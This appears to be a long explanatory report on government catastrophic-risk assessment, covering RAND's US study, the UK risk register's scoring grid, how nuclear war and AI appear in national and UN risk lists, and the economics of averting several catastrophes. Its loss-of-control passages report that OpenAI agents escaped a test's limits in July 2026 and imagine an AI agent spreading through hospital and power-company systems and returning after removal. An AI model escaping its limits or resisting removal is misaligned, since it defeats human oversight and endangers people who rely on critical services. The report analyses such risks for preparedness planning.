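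One disaster could lead to another. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and a nuclear war could leave countries unable to deflect an asteroid. A warmer climate could spread disease to new regions. AI could increase several of these risks, but it could also speed up vaccine development or improve the search for asteroids. The study describes these links but doesn't estimate how much risk they add.

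The assessment's main practical advice is to match the strategy for each risk to how well people understand it and how far the harm would spread. Governments can use existing disaster plans for small asteroids and the local effects of an eruption. Natural pandemics and large asteroids call for joint planning with other countries. For AI, extreme climate change and engineered pandemics, the assessment recommends more research, and strategies that work tolerably well across many scenarios and can change as evidence arrives.

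Nuclear war falls into more than one category. Evacuation and civil defense would help after a limited attack, but a global nuclear war would overwhelm national plans. Preventing a global war requires agreements between rival countries.

The study's advice on AI leaves a gap by treating response and recovery as "not applicable" because there are too many undefined ways for things to go wrong. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that AI mostly amplifies familiar dangers. If an AI-assisted attack shut down the power grid for a month, people would need food, water and medical care, as they would after a solar storm. FEMA can plan for those needs without knowing exactly how the attack would happen.

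### The missing 30-year estimate

The RAND study does not include the 30-year estimate of total risk that section 823 of the U.S. Code requires. The law also requires a ten-year forecast in both words and numbers, but the study only describes which risks will probably rise or fall, not by how much.

It does explain the assessment's limits, as the same section also requires. Willis and colleagues argued that the evidence is good enough to reliably estimate the risk of global catastrophe only for asteroids and supervolcanoes. They also doubted that structured surveys of experts would help much with very new or poorly understood risks.

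By the study's own numbers, nearly all of the total risk would come from the hazards with the weakest evidence, and the total would vary widely depending on whose forecast DHS used. Over 30 years, supereruptions contribute about 0.2% and the largest asteroids almost nothing. Nuclear war contributes between 9% and 60% if Hellman's range is right and any large-scale nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the slightly shorter period to 2050 are 0.83% and 3.4%.

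Still, DHS could have asked a panel of experts to estimate the total risk over 30 years and published the range of answers with a warning about how little they agreed. A range of 2% to 60%, for example, would be a poor basis for a budget, but it would show Congress how uncertain the experts were. Later panels could repeat the exercise.

### How the AI chapter has aged

Two years later, the chapter's view of AI as an amplifier looks more accurate than its view of AI's limits. Willis and colleagues described existing AI systems as narrow, meaning that each works within a single domain, such as classifying images. That description already fit the language models of 2024 poorly, and it is clearly wrong in late 2026, when a single model can write and test software, solve advanced mathematical problems and operate a computer with little supervision. The chapter also cited researchers who thought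 that rapid progress might be a passing phase, but progress has not slowed so far.

The judgment about human disempowerment has held up worst, and it was weakly supported from the start. The chapter cites two works for its claim about the next 30 years, an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are real. Neither subject has much to do with whether people could keep control of a highly capable system.

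RAND soon took the subject more seriously. One of its scientists described in Scientific American proposing a project on whether AI could cause human extinction. The resulting report, from May 2025, examined how nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate) might cause extinction. According to excerpts in The Sociable, RAND found that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it, and that anyone trying would face major constraints. Combining several methods could make extinction more likely.

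That finding is somewhat reassuring, and it fits the 2024 view that AI would do most of its harm through other hazards. But it only concerns extinction, and an AI system could contribute to a war or pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people without coming close to wiping out humanity. In an article featured in a November 2025 RAND newsletter, RAND researchers described six ways AI could cause the next big war but still thought it probably wouldn't.

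By September 2026, RAND had published a paper on US strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* introduced the paper by noting that a growing number of experts believed superintelligence was possible. RAND had earlier assessed the risk of people losing control of AI for DHS. The new paper shows how quickly that question moved from thought exercise to national strategy, though not that people will lose control.

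The AI chapter of RAND's study prominently featured President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than three months after RAND published the study.

The next report is due in December 2033. Until then, the first report could remain the only federal assessment of AI produced under the Act, and its largest recent survey dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

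A full assessment every year would be wasteful because it would involve more than a dozen agencies. DHS could instead review each hazard on its own schedule, perhaps every six or twelve months for AI, and publish an early update after a major change in capability or a serious accident. Willis and colleagues gave some support to this approach in the 2024 study by calling for continual monitoring and strategies that adjust to new information.

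The assessment of nuclear risk would also need early updates. The study notes that human decisions can change the risk rapidly, and a crisis between nuclear powers could make a ten-year forecast obsolete within days.

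## How does a national risk register score a catastrophe?

The UK government scores the most serious sudden dangers to the country on two five-point scales, one for likelihood and one for impact, and plots the results on a grid. This lets emergency planners see 87 risks, from heavy snow to a pandemic, on one chart. RAND chose not to compare hazards this way in its study for the United States. The British method works badly for the most extreme disasters because the highest impact score covers both an event that kills a few thousand people and one that kills millions.

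The grid appears in the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the UK government, publishes for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, describes two versions of the classified document, one marked "Official-Sensitive" and the other "Secret." Local emergency planners receive the "Official-Sensitive" version.

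The 2019 assessment contained about 130 risks, while the public register of 2020 listed only 38. The committee asked the government to publish the Official-Sensitive version except where that would directly endanger national security. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) went some way toward this. It was the first edition based directly on the classified assessment, and it left out information only for specific reasons. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, but it still omits some highly sensitive areas. If a danger is missing from the register, outsiders can't tell whether officials have failed to assess it or have kept the assessment secret.

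### From a department to the grid

Government departments first identify risks in their own policy areas. The health department, for example, is responsible for pandemics. Earlier internal guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, required a risk to have at least about a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year. Based on the rates in RAND's study, the chance of a supereruption somewhere in the world is well above that threshold, while the chance of an impact by an asteroid 3,000 meters wide is far below it.

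The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of the event that planners will prepare for. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials exclude "highly unlikely extremes" at this stage. The scenario for "disease X," a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has identified yet, assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

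The House of Lords committee called the choice of scenario a subjective judgment that falls somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. That judgment can be badly wrong. The 2017 register's scenario for a new infectious disease assumed up to 100 deaths, far fewer than COVID-19 caused.

Experts then challenge the scenario. The earlier internal guidance lists expert groups for subjects such as natural hazards, cyberattacks, economics and human behavior. In a progress report on its response to the Covid inquiry, the UK government (2025) said it had set up five new advisory groups of technical and scientific experts and planned three more.

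After this challenge, the department scores its own scenario using a Cabinet Office spreadsheet, and its chief scientific adviser reviews the scores. The government's chief scientific adviser, senior officials and ministers then approve the full set. One department therefore proposes the risk, writes the scenario, scores it and leads the preparations. Its staff probably know the subject best, but they could have reasons to push the score up to attract money, or down to avoid scrutiny. The expert groups and scientific advisers provide some protection against this.

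Finally, officials plot the risk on the grid. Disease X scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Officials also combine the common consequences of the risks into national planning assumptions, which planners use to write plans that cover many emergencies.

The UK government used to repeat its whole risk assessment process every two years. Since the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the public register has drawn on more regular reassessments by officials.

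### The two scales

The 2026 edition uses these bands:

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | More than 25% | Catastrophic |

Each likelihood band starts at five times the probability at which the band below it starts. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely.

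The impact score covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behavior, security, the international order and the environment. In the 2026 edition, a "moderate" impact means up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. If the bands for deaths also rise fivefold, "significant" ends at 1,000 deaths and "catastrophic" begins there. The government's guide sets no upper limit for "catastrophic," which it describes only as the biggest impacts, such as large numbers of deaths and high economic costs.

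Officials have changed how they combine the seven kinds of harm into an overall score. John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that the score was an average and was not meaningful. An event that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for everything else would average about 1.6, so a disaster with a huge death toll could look fairly minor. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences now drive the score, which should largely fix this problem.

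### Where the impact scale runs out

Suppose one disaster would kill 2,000 people in the UK and another would kill 20 million, and each has a 1% chance of happening in the next five years. Both get the top impact score of 5 and the same likelihood score, so they share a cell. But the expected number of deaths (the death toll multiplied by the probability) is 20 for the first and 200,000 for the second. Moving the threshold for the top band to 500 or 1,500 deaths would not separate them, because the band has no upper limit.

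Risk analysts call this range compression, and it affects the real register. In 2026, disease X shares a cell with a water supply failure. Officials raised the water risk's score to 5 after further analysis showed that a failure would affect essential services much more than they had expected. That disruption could justify the score even if few people died, whereas the 2017 register estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000.

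The grid can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the disaster that kills 20 million has a 0.5% chance, and the one that kills 2,000 has a 4% chance. The larger disaster now scores 2 for likelihood and the smaller one scores 3, so the smaller one looks worse. But the expected deaths are 100,000 for the larger disaster and 80 for the smaller one.

Tony Cox, a risk analyst, studied such errors mathematically in 2008. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), he found that they can be especially common when likelihood falls as impact rises, and that ranking risks at random can then be more accurate than using a matrix. Many natural hazards follow this pattern, including asteroids, since small ones hit far more often than large ones. Cox's finding is a reason not to use the UK grid to choose between rare disasters. It doesn't prove that the grid does worse than chance overall, because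 some of its most severe risks, such as disease X, are also among the more likely ones.

The lowest likelihood band has a similar problem because it has no lower limit. At RAND's rates, the chance over the next five years is about 0.03% for a supereruption and about 0.00005% for a 3,000-meter asteroid impact. The eruption is more than 600 times as likely, but both would score 1.

Some critics would drop the grid. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with such grids and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. These methods would avoid range compression, but the numbers they need often don't exist. The House of Lords committee noted that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for deliberate attacks.

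A simpler fix would be to add more impact bands. If each new band covered death tolls five times as high as those in the last, 2,000 deaths would still score 5, but 20 million would score 11. Officials would need only a rough estimate of deaths, and the committee thought impact was often easier to estimate than likelihood.

The government has kept the five-point scale. It can reasonably argue that the scale exists to help planners, and that any risk scored 5 already gets special attention. By 2025, the Cabinet Office had written a central operational plan for each catastrophic risk. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, also warned the committee against using a risk's position on the grid to decide how much attention it deserves. But the 2026 guide says consistent scoring lets people compare threats accurately and prioritize their actions, and the grid doesn't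 provide enough information to do that for the most severe risks.

Readers may also misunderstand the scores, because a one-point increase can represent a fivefold increase in likelihood. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two online experiments with 2,699 participants, using the likelihood ranges from the UK register. People understood the grid better when the labels rose in proportion to the values, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, but the grid was not always better than a short written description. The register's 2026 edition still uses scores from 1 to 5, although it prints the percentages beside the likelihood scores.

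### A window of a few years

A likelihood score depends on the period it covers. In the 2019 assessment, officials estimated the chance that each risk would occur within two years. Roger Hargreaves, who led the Cabinet Office team responsible for the assessment, defended the short window because predictions become less certain over longer periods, but Vallance told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer."

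The committee recommended a five-year window, with a separate 15-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most significant ones. The government adopted the five-year window for accidents and natural hazards but uses two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats can change much faster. The 2026 guide doesn't mention a 15-year assessment.

The length of the time window can change a score. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has slightly less than a 0.2% chance of happening in two years, 0.5% in five years and 3% in 30 years. On the register's scale, those chances score 1, 2 and 3.

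If every hazard had a constant annual chance, a longer window would raise all the likelihoods without changing their order much. The window's length matters more for a risk that is growing. A new technology might pose almost no danger in the next five years but a severe one in fifteen, and a short window would keep its score low until the danger was close. By then it might be too late for preparations that take a decade, such as rebuilding part of the power grid.

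The Cabinet Office scores attacks and other risks on the same five-point scale so that people can compare them, but using two different time windows partly defeats that purpose. Suppose an attack and an accident each have a 0.3% chance of happening in any given year. The attack has a 0.6% chance over two years and scores 2, while the accident has a 1.5% chance over five years and scores 3, so the accident looks more likely even though the two are equally likely. Vallance had already warned the committee that calculating the two kinds of likelihood differently could skew planning and funding.

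Officials could largely avoid this by publishing an annual likelihood alongside each score. They could still use a shorter window for attacks when deciding how often to update the estimate.

### Acute and chronic risks

The register scores only acute risks. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis (2025) described these as discrete events that require an emergency response. The register leaves out chronic risks, which are long-running problems that gradually damage the economy, security or people's way of life. The government's examples include climate change, resistance to antibiotics and other medicines, and the evolving impact of AI.

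The House of Lords committee criticized the assessment for failing to account for chronic risks. In July 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers 26 such risks using a different method.

The split makes practical sense. A flood has a beginning and an end, so officials can estimate the chance that one will occur within five years. It makes little sense to ask the same question about drug resistance, which is already here and getting worse. Emergency services also need scenarios they can rehearse, and it is hard to run an exercise for a trend that unfolds over decades.

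The disadvantage is that chronic risks aren't on the grid, so readers can't compare them directly with acute ones. The government tries to connect the two by requiring departments to show at every update how chronic risks affect acute events. Climate change, for example, can raise the likelihood or impact scores for floods and heat waves.

This works well when a chronic risk makes a familiar emergency more common or more severe, but less well when the harm never takes the form of a single emergency. If drug resistance slowly made routine surgery too dangerous, many thousands of people could die each year without any one event for a department to score. A chronic risk could also lead to a sudden catastrophe unlike anything on the register, leaving departments with no existing scenario to adjust.

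### What else the 2021 reviews changed

The Cabinet Office commissioned an outside review in January 2021, during the House of Lords inquiry. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons from that review, which drew on 17 case studies of how companies and public bodies assess risk. The Academy recommended basing decisions more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood, considering several scenarios for each risk, and reviewing fast-changing risks more often. For the 2021/22 assessment, the government adopted many of the Academy's 13 recommendations.

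In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK government accepted many of the House of Lords report's recommendations, rejected two and promised to consider others. It defended using a single, consistent method for all risks but agreed that the method needed improvement.

The use of scenarios has changed slowly. Three current or former chief scientific advisers told the committee that one scenario per risk might not be enough, since the same kind of disaster can unfold in very different ways. The government has issued guidance to departments on variations, and in 2025 it planned a further review of how to make additional scenarios more prominent. Additional scenarios matter a great deal for extreme risks. For example, a pandemic that kills 1% of those infected would require different plans from one that kills 30%, and a single scenario can represent only one of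 them.

Both reviews also criticized the practice of assessing risks separately. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures in one set of tests caused failures in other infrastructure. The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios. Jarvis (2026) said in another written answer, *National Security*, that officials encourage policymakers to look for linked and compound risks at every update.

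The committee had less success in getting the register shortened. It complained that the 2020 edition was a cumbersome 140-page PDF and asked for an interactive website. The government has built a digital version of the classified assessment for officials, but the 2026 public register is a 223-page PDF. A 25-page guide introduces the register to new readers.

The most important proposal came from the committee, which wanted a second grid that plotted impact against vulnerability, meaning how badly prepared the country is for each risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, has also called for vulnerability assessments of acute risks. In 2025 the government began developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that would consider both the impact of a wider range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them.

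This approach could be especially useful for unprecedented disasters. Experts may never agree on the chance of a months-long national blackout, but officials can find out how much generator fuel hospitals have and how quickly they could get more. However, like the impact score, a vulnerability score might give the worst possible rating both to a disaster that killed 2 million people and to one that killed 20 million, because either would overwhelm the country. The 2026 register still plots likelihood against impact.

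## Where do nuclear war and AI appear in national risk registers?

The UK's National Risk Register covers nuclear war only between other countries. The government has a separate, secret scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK. It treats AI as a long-running problem that makes other dangers worse, so AI has no score of its own on the register's grid. In New Zealand, two researchers argue that official work on hazards misses both nuclear war and AI.

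### Nuclear entries in the UK register

The main nuclear entry in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies," in which a state misreads another's intentions and launches a nuclear strike. The reasonable worst-case scenario is a limited nuclear war between two states. Because the entry excludes wars involving UK allies such as the United States or France, a war between India and Pakistan is probably the clearest example.

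The register also covers terrorist attacks and accidents that could release radiation. The table compares the last two editions, using the grid in the UK government's guide for 2026. The impact scores are the same in both editions.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood, 2025 | Likelihood, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between two other states | 4 | 5% to 25% | 1% to 5% |
| Larger terrorist attack using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material | 5 | 0.2% to 1% | Less than 0.2% |
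| Accident at a UK civil nuclear site | 5 | Less than 0.2% | Less than 0.2% |
| Radiation release from a nuclear site overseas | 5 | Less than 0.2% | Less than 0.2% |

The assessed likelihood of nuclear miscalculation fell by one band, or roughly fivefold. The guide's summary of what changed in 2026 doesn't mention this, so readers can't tell whether officials think miscalculation has become less likely or have changed how they estimate it.

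It is also unclear whether officials used the two-year window for malicious risks or the five-year window for the rest, since a nuclear strike launched by mistake against a third country doesn't clearly belong to either group. A chance of 1% to 5% is about 0.2% to 1% a year over five years, or 0.5% to 2.5% a year over two. Both ranges overlap with Martin Hellman's estimate of 0.3% to 3%, which RAND reported, but Hellman was estimating the chance of a much larger war.

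The impact score of 4 for nuclear war is lower than the 5 for a failure of the UK water supply because officials score mainly the harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. In the 2025 edition, a 4 corresponds to between 201 and 1,000 deaths, or economic costs in the billions of pounds. A war that killed tens of millions of people in South Asia could therefore rank below a British water failure. This scoring makes sense for a document meant to help British planners prepare, but it means readers can't use the grid to identify the most dangerous risks for the world.

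Even the harm described for the UK depends on what officials include. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, a web page that uses the entry's pre-2026 number, describes a famine caused by fallout and the war's effect on the climate. More countries would then compete for imported food, and the price of basic foods in the UK would rise dramatically. The 2025 edition mentions neither famine nor food prices. It describes economic disruption, migration, and possible tensions within communities in the UK that have ties to the region.

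A planner who read the web page might think about food reserves or rationing, while one who read the 2025 edition would think mostly about refugees. Both versions give the same official response, which would do little about a food shortage at home: civilian staff who can monitor radiation, humanitarian aid, and border staff ready for more arrivals.

The 2025 edition mentions a nuclear attack on the UK only in a footnote, which confirms that a scenario exists at a higher classification. The government discloses only slightly more about conventional war. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* describes missile strikes and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but the risk's position on the grid is classified. In another scenario, a hostile state invades a NATO ally, and the alliance fails to drive it out. The public text doesn't discuss whether either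 side might use nuclear weapons.

Officials do prepare for war through other channels. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the government is updating its "War Books," the classified crisis plans that it last revised in 2004. In 2027 it will also hold its largest home defense exercise in decades, Operation Albiston Shadow, to test how well it copes with hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. The exact scenario will remain classified, so outsiders won't learn whether it includes a nuclear threat.

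### The new risks of 2026

The government added seven risks to the register in July 2026. The press release and the guide name eight between them, so the two documents must group some of them differently:

- interference in the democratic process
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on police systems
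- "digital resilience failure," based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

None of these is a nuclear risk, and none is about AI itself. The Cabinet Office did link the new cyber risks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. The guide explains that AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and allow less skilled people to carry them out. AI therefore affects the register by changing the scores of other risks, but the grid doesn't show what those scores would have been without AI.

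### AI as a chronic risk

The main official account of AI is in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which groups AI with technology and cybersecurity risks. The analysis has no separate entry for nuclear war, but it does have one for threats from other states.

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced the analysis together. They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks could affect one another, but did not score the risks. The analysis describes each risk and how it might develop, but doesn't show whether AI is a bigger danger than, for example, plant pests.

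The AI chapter focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It warns that progress could outpace safety measures. Its review of current evidence covers biased decisions, corrupted training data, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and energy use. Most of these harms build up gradually or come from criminals using AI, so they fit the chronic category fairly well.

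The harder case is loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of Parliament, asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. In a written reply of February 25, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed and Jarvis, 2026), the minister Dan Jarvis neither promised to include them nor ruled it out. He said the government keeps all the register's risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register that included loss-of-control scenarios. When the new edition of the national register came out in July, the government did not name loss of control among the additions.

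In another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, given in March, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) acknowledged that many experts take the possibility seriously. Asked how departments coordinate their preparations for it, Narayan pointed to research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI.

A scenario that appears only in one department's register may never reach local emergency planners, who use the national assessment. These planners include the 38 Local Resilience Forums in England, which bring together the police, fire services, hospitals and councils. There are still reasonable arguments for leaving these scenarios with specialists. The technology department probably understood them better than anyone at the Cabinet Office, and a crude entry in the national register could mislead planners.

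Loss of control could also count as an acute risk under the government's definition. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the incident that September. An escape happens at a particular time, and a severe one could become an emergency within hours. Officials could write a reasonable worst-case scenario in which an AI agent spreads through the computers of hospitals and power companies and keeps coming back after engineers remove it.

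In the first few days after a loss of control of AI, hospitals would need the same generators and paper records as in a cyberattack or digital outage, which the register already covers. The response would differ after that, because governments can deter, negotiate with or arrest human attackers, and ordinary faults don't adapt to the repair team. An entry for loss of control would make planners ask who has the authority to shut down a system that many businesses depend on, and how quickly they could do it.

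### New Zealand and dangers that start abroad

In August 2025, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and Ministry for the Environment published a draft briefing on long-term resilience to hazards. In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) praised the draft for emphasising action before disasters happen and recognising that some could be catastrophic, but argued that it concentrated on familiar local natural hazards and left out global catastrophic risk.

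Boyd and Wilson's list of missing dangers includes nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions in other countries, engineered pandemics and failures of advanced AI. All of these could start far from New Zealand and still cut off its supplies. Boyd and Wilson think existing institutions overlook them partly because many come from human activity, and the country's civil defense system and Natural Hazards Commission do not readily accommodate such risks.

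New Zealand would probably be one of the better places to live through a nuclear war because it is remote, grows a lot of food and has plenty of renewable energy. An earlier project by the same researchers concluded that the main danger to the country from a war in the Northern Hemisphere would be a long breakdown in trade. Farmers need imported fuel to run their machinery, so the country could have fertile land and still struggle to harvest and distribute food. A nuclear winter would also reduce yields.

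If Boyd and Wilson are right, the omission has practical consequences. They suggest minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport, biofuel made from local crops, and a national food security strategy that includes nuclear and volcanic winters. For AI, they suggest keeping human oversight of critical systems, adding "kill switches," and building infrastructure in separate modules so that one failure doesn't bring down everything. A country that plans only for local earthquakes and floods might do few of these things, because it would expect help and supplies from overseas.

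They also propose making someone responsible for asking about such risks, for example a chief risk officer, or a parliamentary commissioner for catastrophic risk who would be independent of the government.

Boyd and Wilson are not neutral, since both research global catastrophes and Boyd runs a charity devoted to how islands could help humanity survive them. The document they criticized was also only a draft, and it was a briefing on hazards rather than a full national risk register. Still, their central point doesn't depend on nuclear war being likely, because a long interruption in fuel imports could have several causes, and the country would face the same problem at harvest time whatever the cause.

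### International lists and surveys

Some official lists outside the UK do include AI. Boyd and Wilson cite a 2024 list from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organization, which includes AI alongside cyberattacks, ecosystem collapse and the breakdown of democracy. A foresight list is meant to make officials think about what could happen, but it doesn't assign each danger to a department that must prepare for it.

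The United Nations' risk lists differ in how they treat war. Boyd and Wilson note that its 2025 Hazard Information Profiles include asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions but not nuclear war, although armed conflict appears elsewhere. The UN's Global Risk Report treats large-scale war as a risk in itself. For the 2026 edition, the UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. Respondents considered inaction on climate change the most important, while concern about AI and other frontier technologies rose sharply. War had also become much more prominent, and 36% expected a large-scale war within a year.

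The 36% is the share of respondents who said they expected a war, not the probability of one. That share could be 0% if every respondent put the chance of war at 40%, or 100% if they all put it at 60%. The figure also covers large-scale war in general, and most wars are not nuclear.

Rankings from such surveys can look more precise than they are. An earlier edition of the *UN Global Risk Report* ranked large-scale war 10th, with an importance score of 32.6, and weapons of mass destruction 16th, with 31.1. The top risk scored 37.2. A small change in opinion, or in who answered, could have moved war or weapons of mass destruction several places.

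New pandemics and other biological risks fell further in perceived importance than any other risk in the 2026 survey. The UN noted that six years had passed since the COVID-19 pandemic. Yet the UK's 2026 register still rated a pandemic among its most serious risks. A government that set its budget by the survey could cut pandemic preparation just because people had become less concerned about pandemics.

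Perception surveys can still show which risks people in different countries would support action on. Respondents to the UN survey thought joint action by governments would work best. Surveys can also show how risk rankings change with the time horizon. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over the next two years but 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The UK register covers only the next two to five years, so it could leave out much of what worries these respondents even if officials fully agreed with them.

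### Why the gaps exist

The table compares the main lists. They are too few to show what governments generally do, but the differences between them help explain why some risks are missing.

| List | Nuclear war | AI | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register | Lists a war between other states; an attack on the UK is classified | A factor in other risks | Departments own the risks, but the 2025 nuclear entry names none |
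| UK chronic risks | No separate entry | A risk in itself, without a score | The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote the analysis |
| New Zealand draft briefing | Left out, according to Boyd and Wilson | Left out, according to Boyd and Wilson | The prime minister's department and the environment ministry |
| First US assessment | One of six hazards | One of six hazards, mainly as an amplifier | DHS and FEMA requested it |
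| UN survey | Covers large-scale war | A risk in itself | Nobody has to act on the results |

Secrecy explains why the UK's public risk register omits a nuclear attack on the UK. Publishing the scenario could reveal which targets the government worries about or where its defenses are weak. But the government already groups similar terrorist attacks and plots only the average score for each group, and it could do the same for attacks on the UK by other states. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the register's treatment of AI, since ministers have publicly confirmed that loss-of-control scenarios exist.

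A lack of data is a more plausible reason to leave out AI. A House of Lords Library briefing describes both the likelihood and the impact of losing control of AI as uncertain. However, the register already includes very uncertain risks and shows a range around each score. For the new digital outage risk, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the likelihood runs from 1% to more than 25%, and the impact from moderate to catastrophic. Officials could publish an entry for loss of control with equally wide ranges.

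Planners may also see little point in listing a danger they can't do anything about. RAND took roughly this view of AI in its study for the US government, marking response and recovery as "not applicable." This reasoning can fail when a government can prepare for a danger it can't prevent. Neither the UK nor New Zealand could do much to stop a nuclear war between two other countries, but both could store fuel and food, and the UK already prepares to receive refugees.

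Deciding which department should be responsible is harder. A nuclear war abroad would involve diplomats, border staff, radiation experts and officials who deal with food prices, so any single department would see only part of the problem. Similarly, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that federal agencies assess nuclear risks separately. This may suit each agency's needs, but it limits wider consideration of what drives the overall risk.

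The UK had a technology department whose register already included loss-of-control scenarios, so a missing department can't be the whole explanation for AI. The larger obstacle was probably the decision to classify AI as a chronic risk, which put the whole subject outside the grid, including the parts that could become emergencies. Responsibility for AI may since have become less clear. By September 2026, Narayan was minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. The joint role could still help, because the Cabinet Office also publishes the national register.

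The UK government has a good general defense for leaving risks out of its National Risk Register. The 2025 edition is meant to cover a representative set of risks rather than every danger, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. On this view, omitting a risk does little harm if its consequences appear under other entries.

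Planning from the other risks in the register works fairly well for an AI-assisted cyberattack, which would look much like the attacks already listed, but less well for a nuclear winter. The 2025 edition's only entry about the food supply itself concerns contamination, so planners would find little reason to prepare for several years of bad harvests around the world.

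## What is gained by handling catastrophic risks together?

By handling catastrophic risks together, a government could choose better which dangers to spend money on, because the value of averting one catastrophe depends on what else might go wrong and what else the government is paying for. It could also build shared capacity, such as food reserves and backup command posts. The economic case for choosing jointly is sound, but it matters mainly for very expensive policies. Shared capacity helps more after a disaster than in preventing one, and it would hardly help at all in some AI catastrophes.

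### Where one-at-a-time decisions go wrong

Economists usually judge a public project on its own. A dam is worth building if it prevents more flood damage than it costs to build. Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this rule can fail for catastrophes. A dam barely affects a country's total wealth, but averting a catastrophe may cost or save so much that it changes the value of every other project.

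In their model, a society's consumption (roughly, everything its people use) grows at a steady rate. Several kinds of catastrophe strike at random, each with a known average frequency, and each strike permanently cuts consumption by some fraction. The same kind can strike more than once. The benefit of eliminating one kind, *w*, is the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost, *t*, is the share they would have to give up through a permanent tax.

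If there were only one kind of catastrophe, society should avert it whenever people would give up more consumption to do so than it costs. With more than one, the benefit of averting each depends on which others remain. Martin and Pindyck give an example of two catastrophes that are each certain to halve future consumption. People would give up 33% of their consumption to avert one if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other were coming too, because losses hurt more when people are already poor. To avert both, they would give up 60%, less than the 80% reached by adding 40% for each. A study that ignores other risks therefore undervalues work on its own risk, while a government that adds up the separate benefits overvalues the whole program.

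To compare combinations of projects, Martin and Pindyck convert *w* and *t* into changes in well-being, called *B* and *K*. The conversion depends on risk aversion, which measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to people when they are poorer. At a risk aversion of 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, and the formulas are short:

1 + B = 1 / (1 − w)

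1 + K = 1 / (1 − t)

For any other level of risk aversion, η, raise each right-hand side to the power η − 1. The benefits of several projects add up, but their costs multiply. The society should avert whichever set of catastrophes has the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of every B) / (the product of every 1 + K)

Suppose a society with a risk aversion of 2 faces engineered pandemics and nuclear war. For each threat, people would give up 50% of their consumption to eliminate it, and eliminating it would cost 40% of consumption. So *w* is 0.5, *t* is 0.4, *B* is 1, and 1 + *K* is about 1.67.

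| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Avert one | (1 + 1) / 1.67 | 1.2 |
| Avert both | (1 + 1 + 1) / (1.67 × 1.67) | 1.08 |

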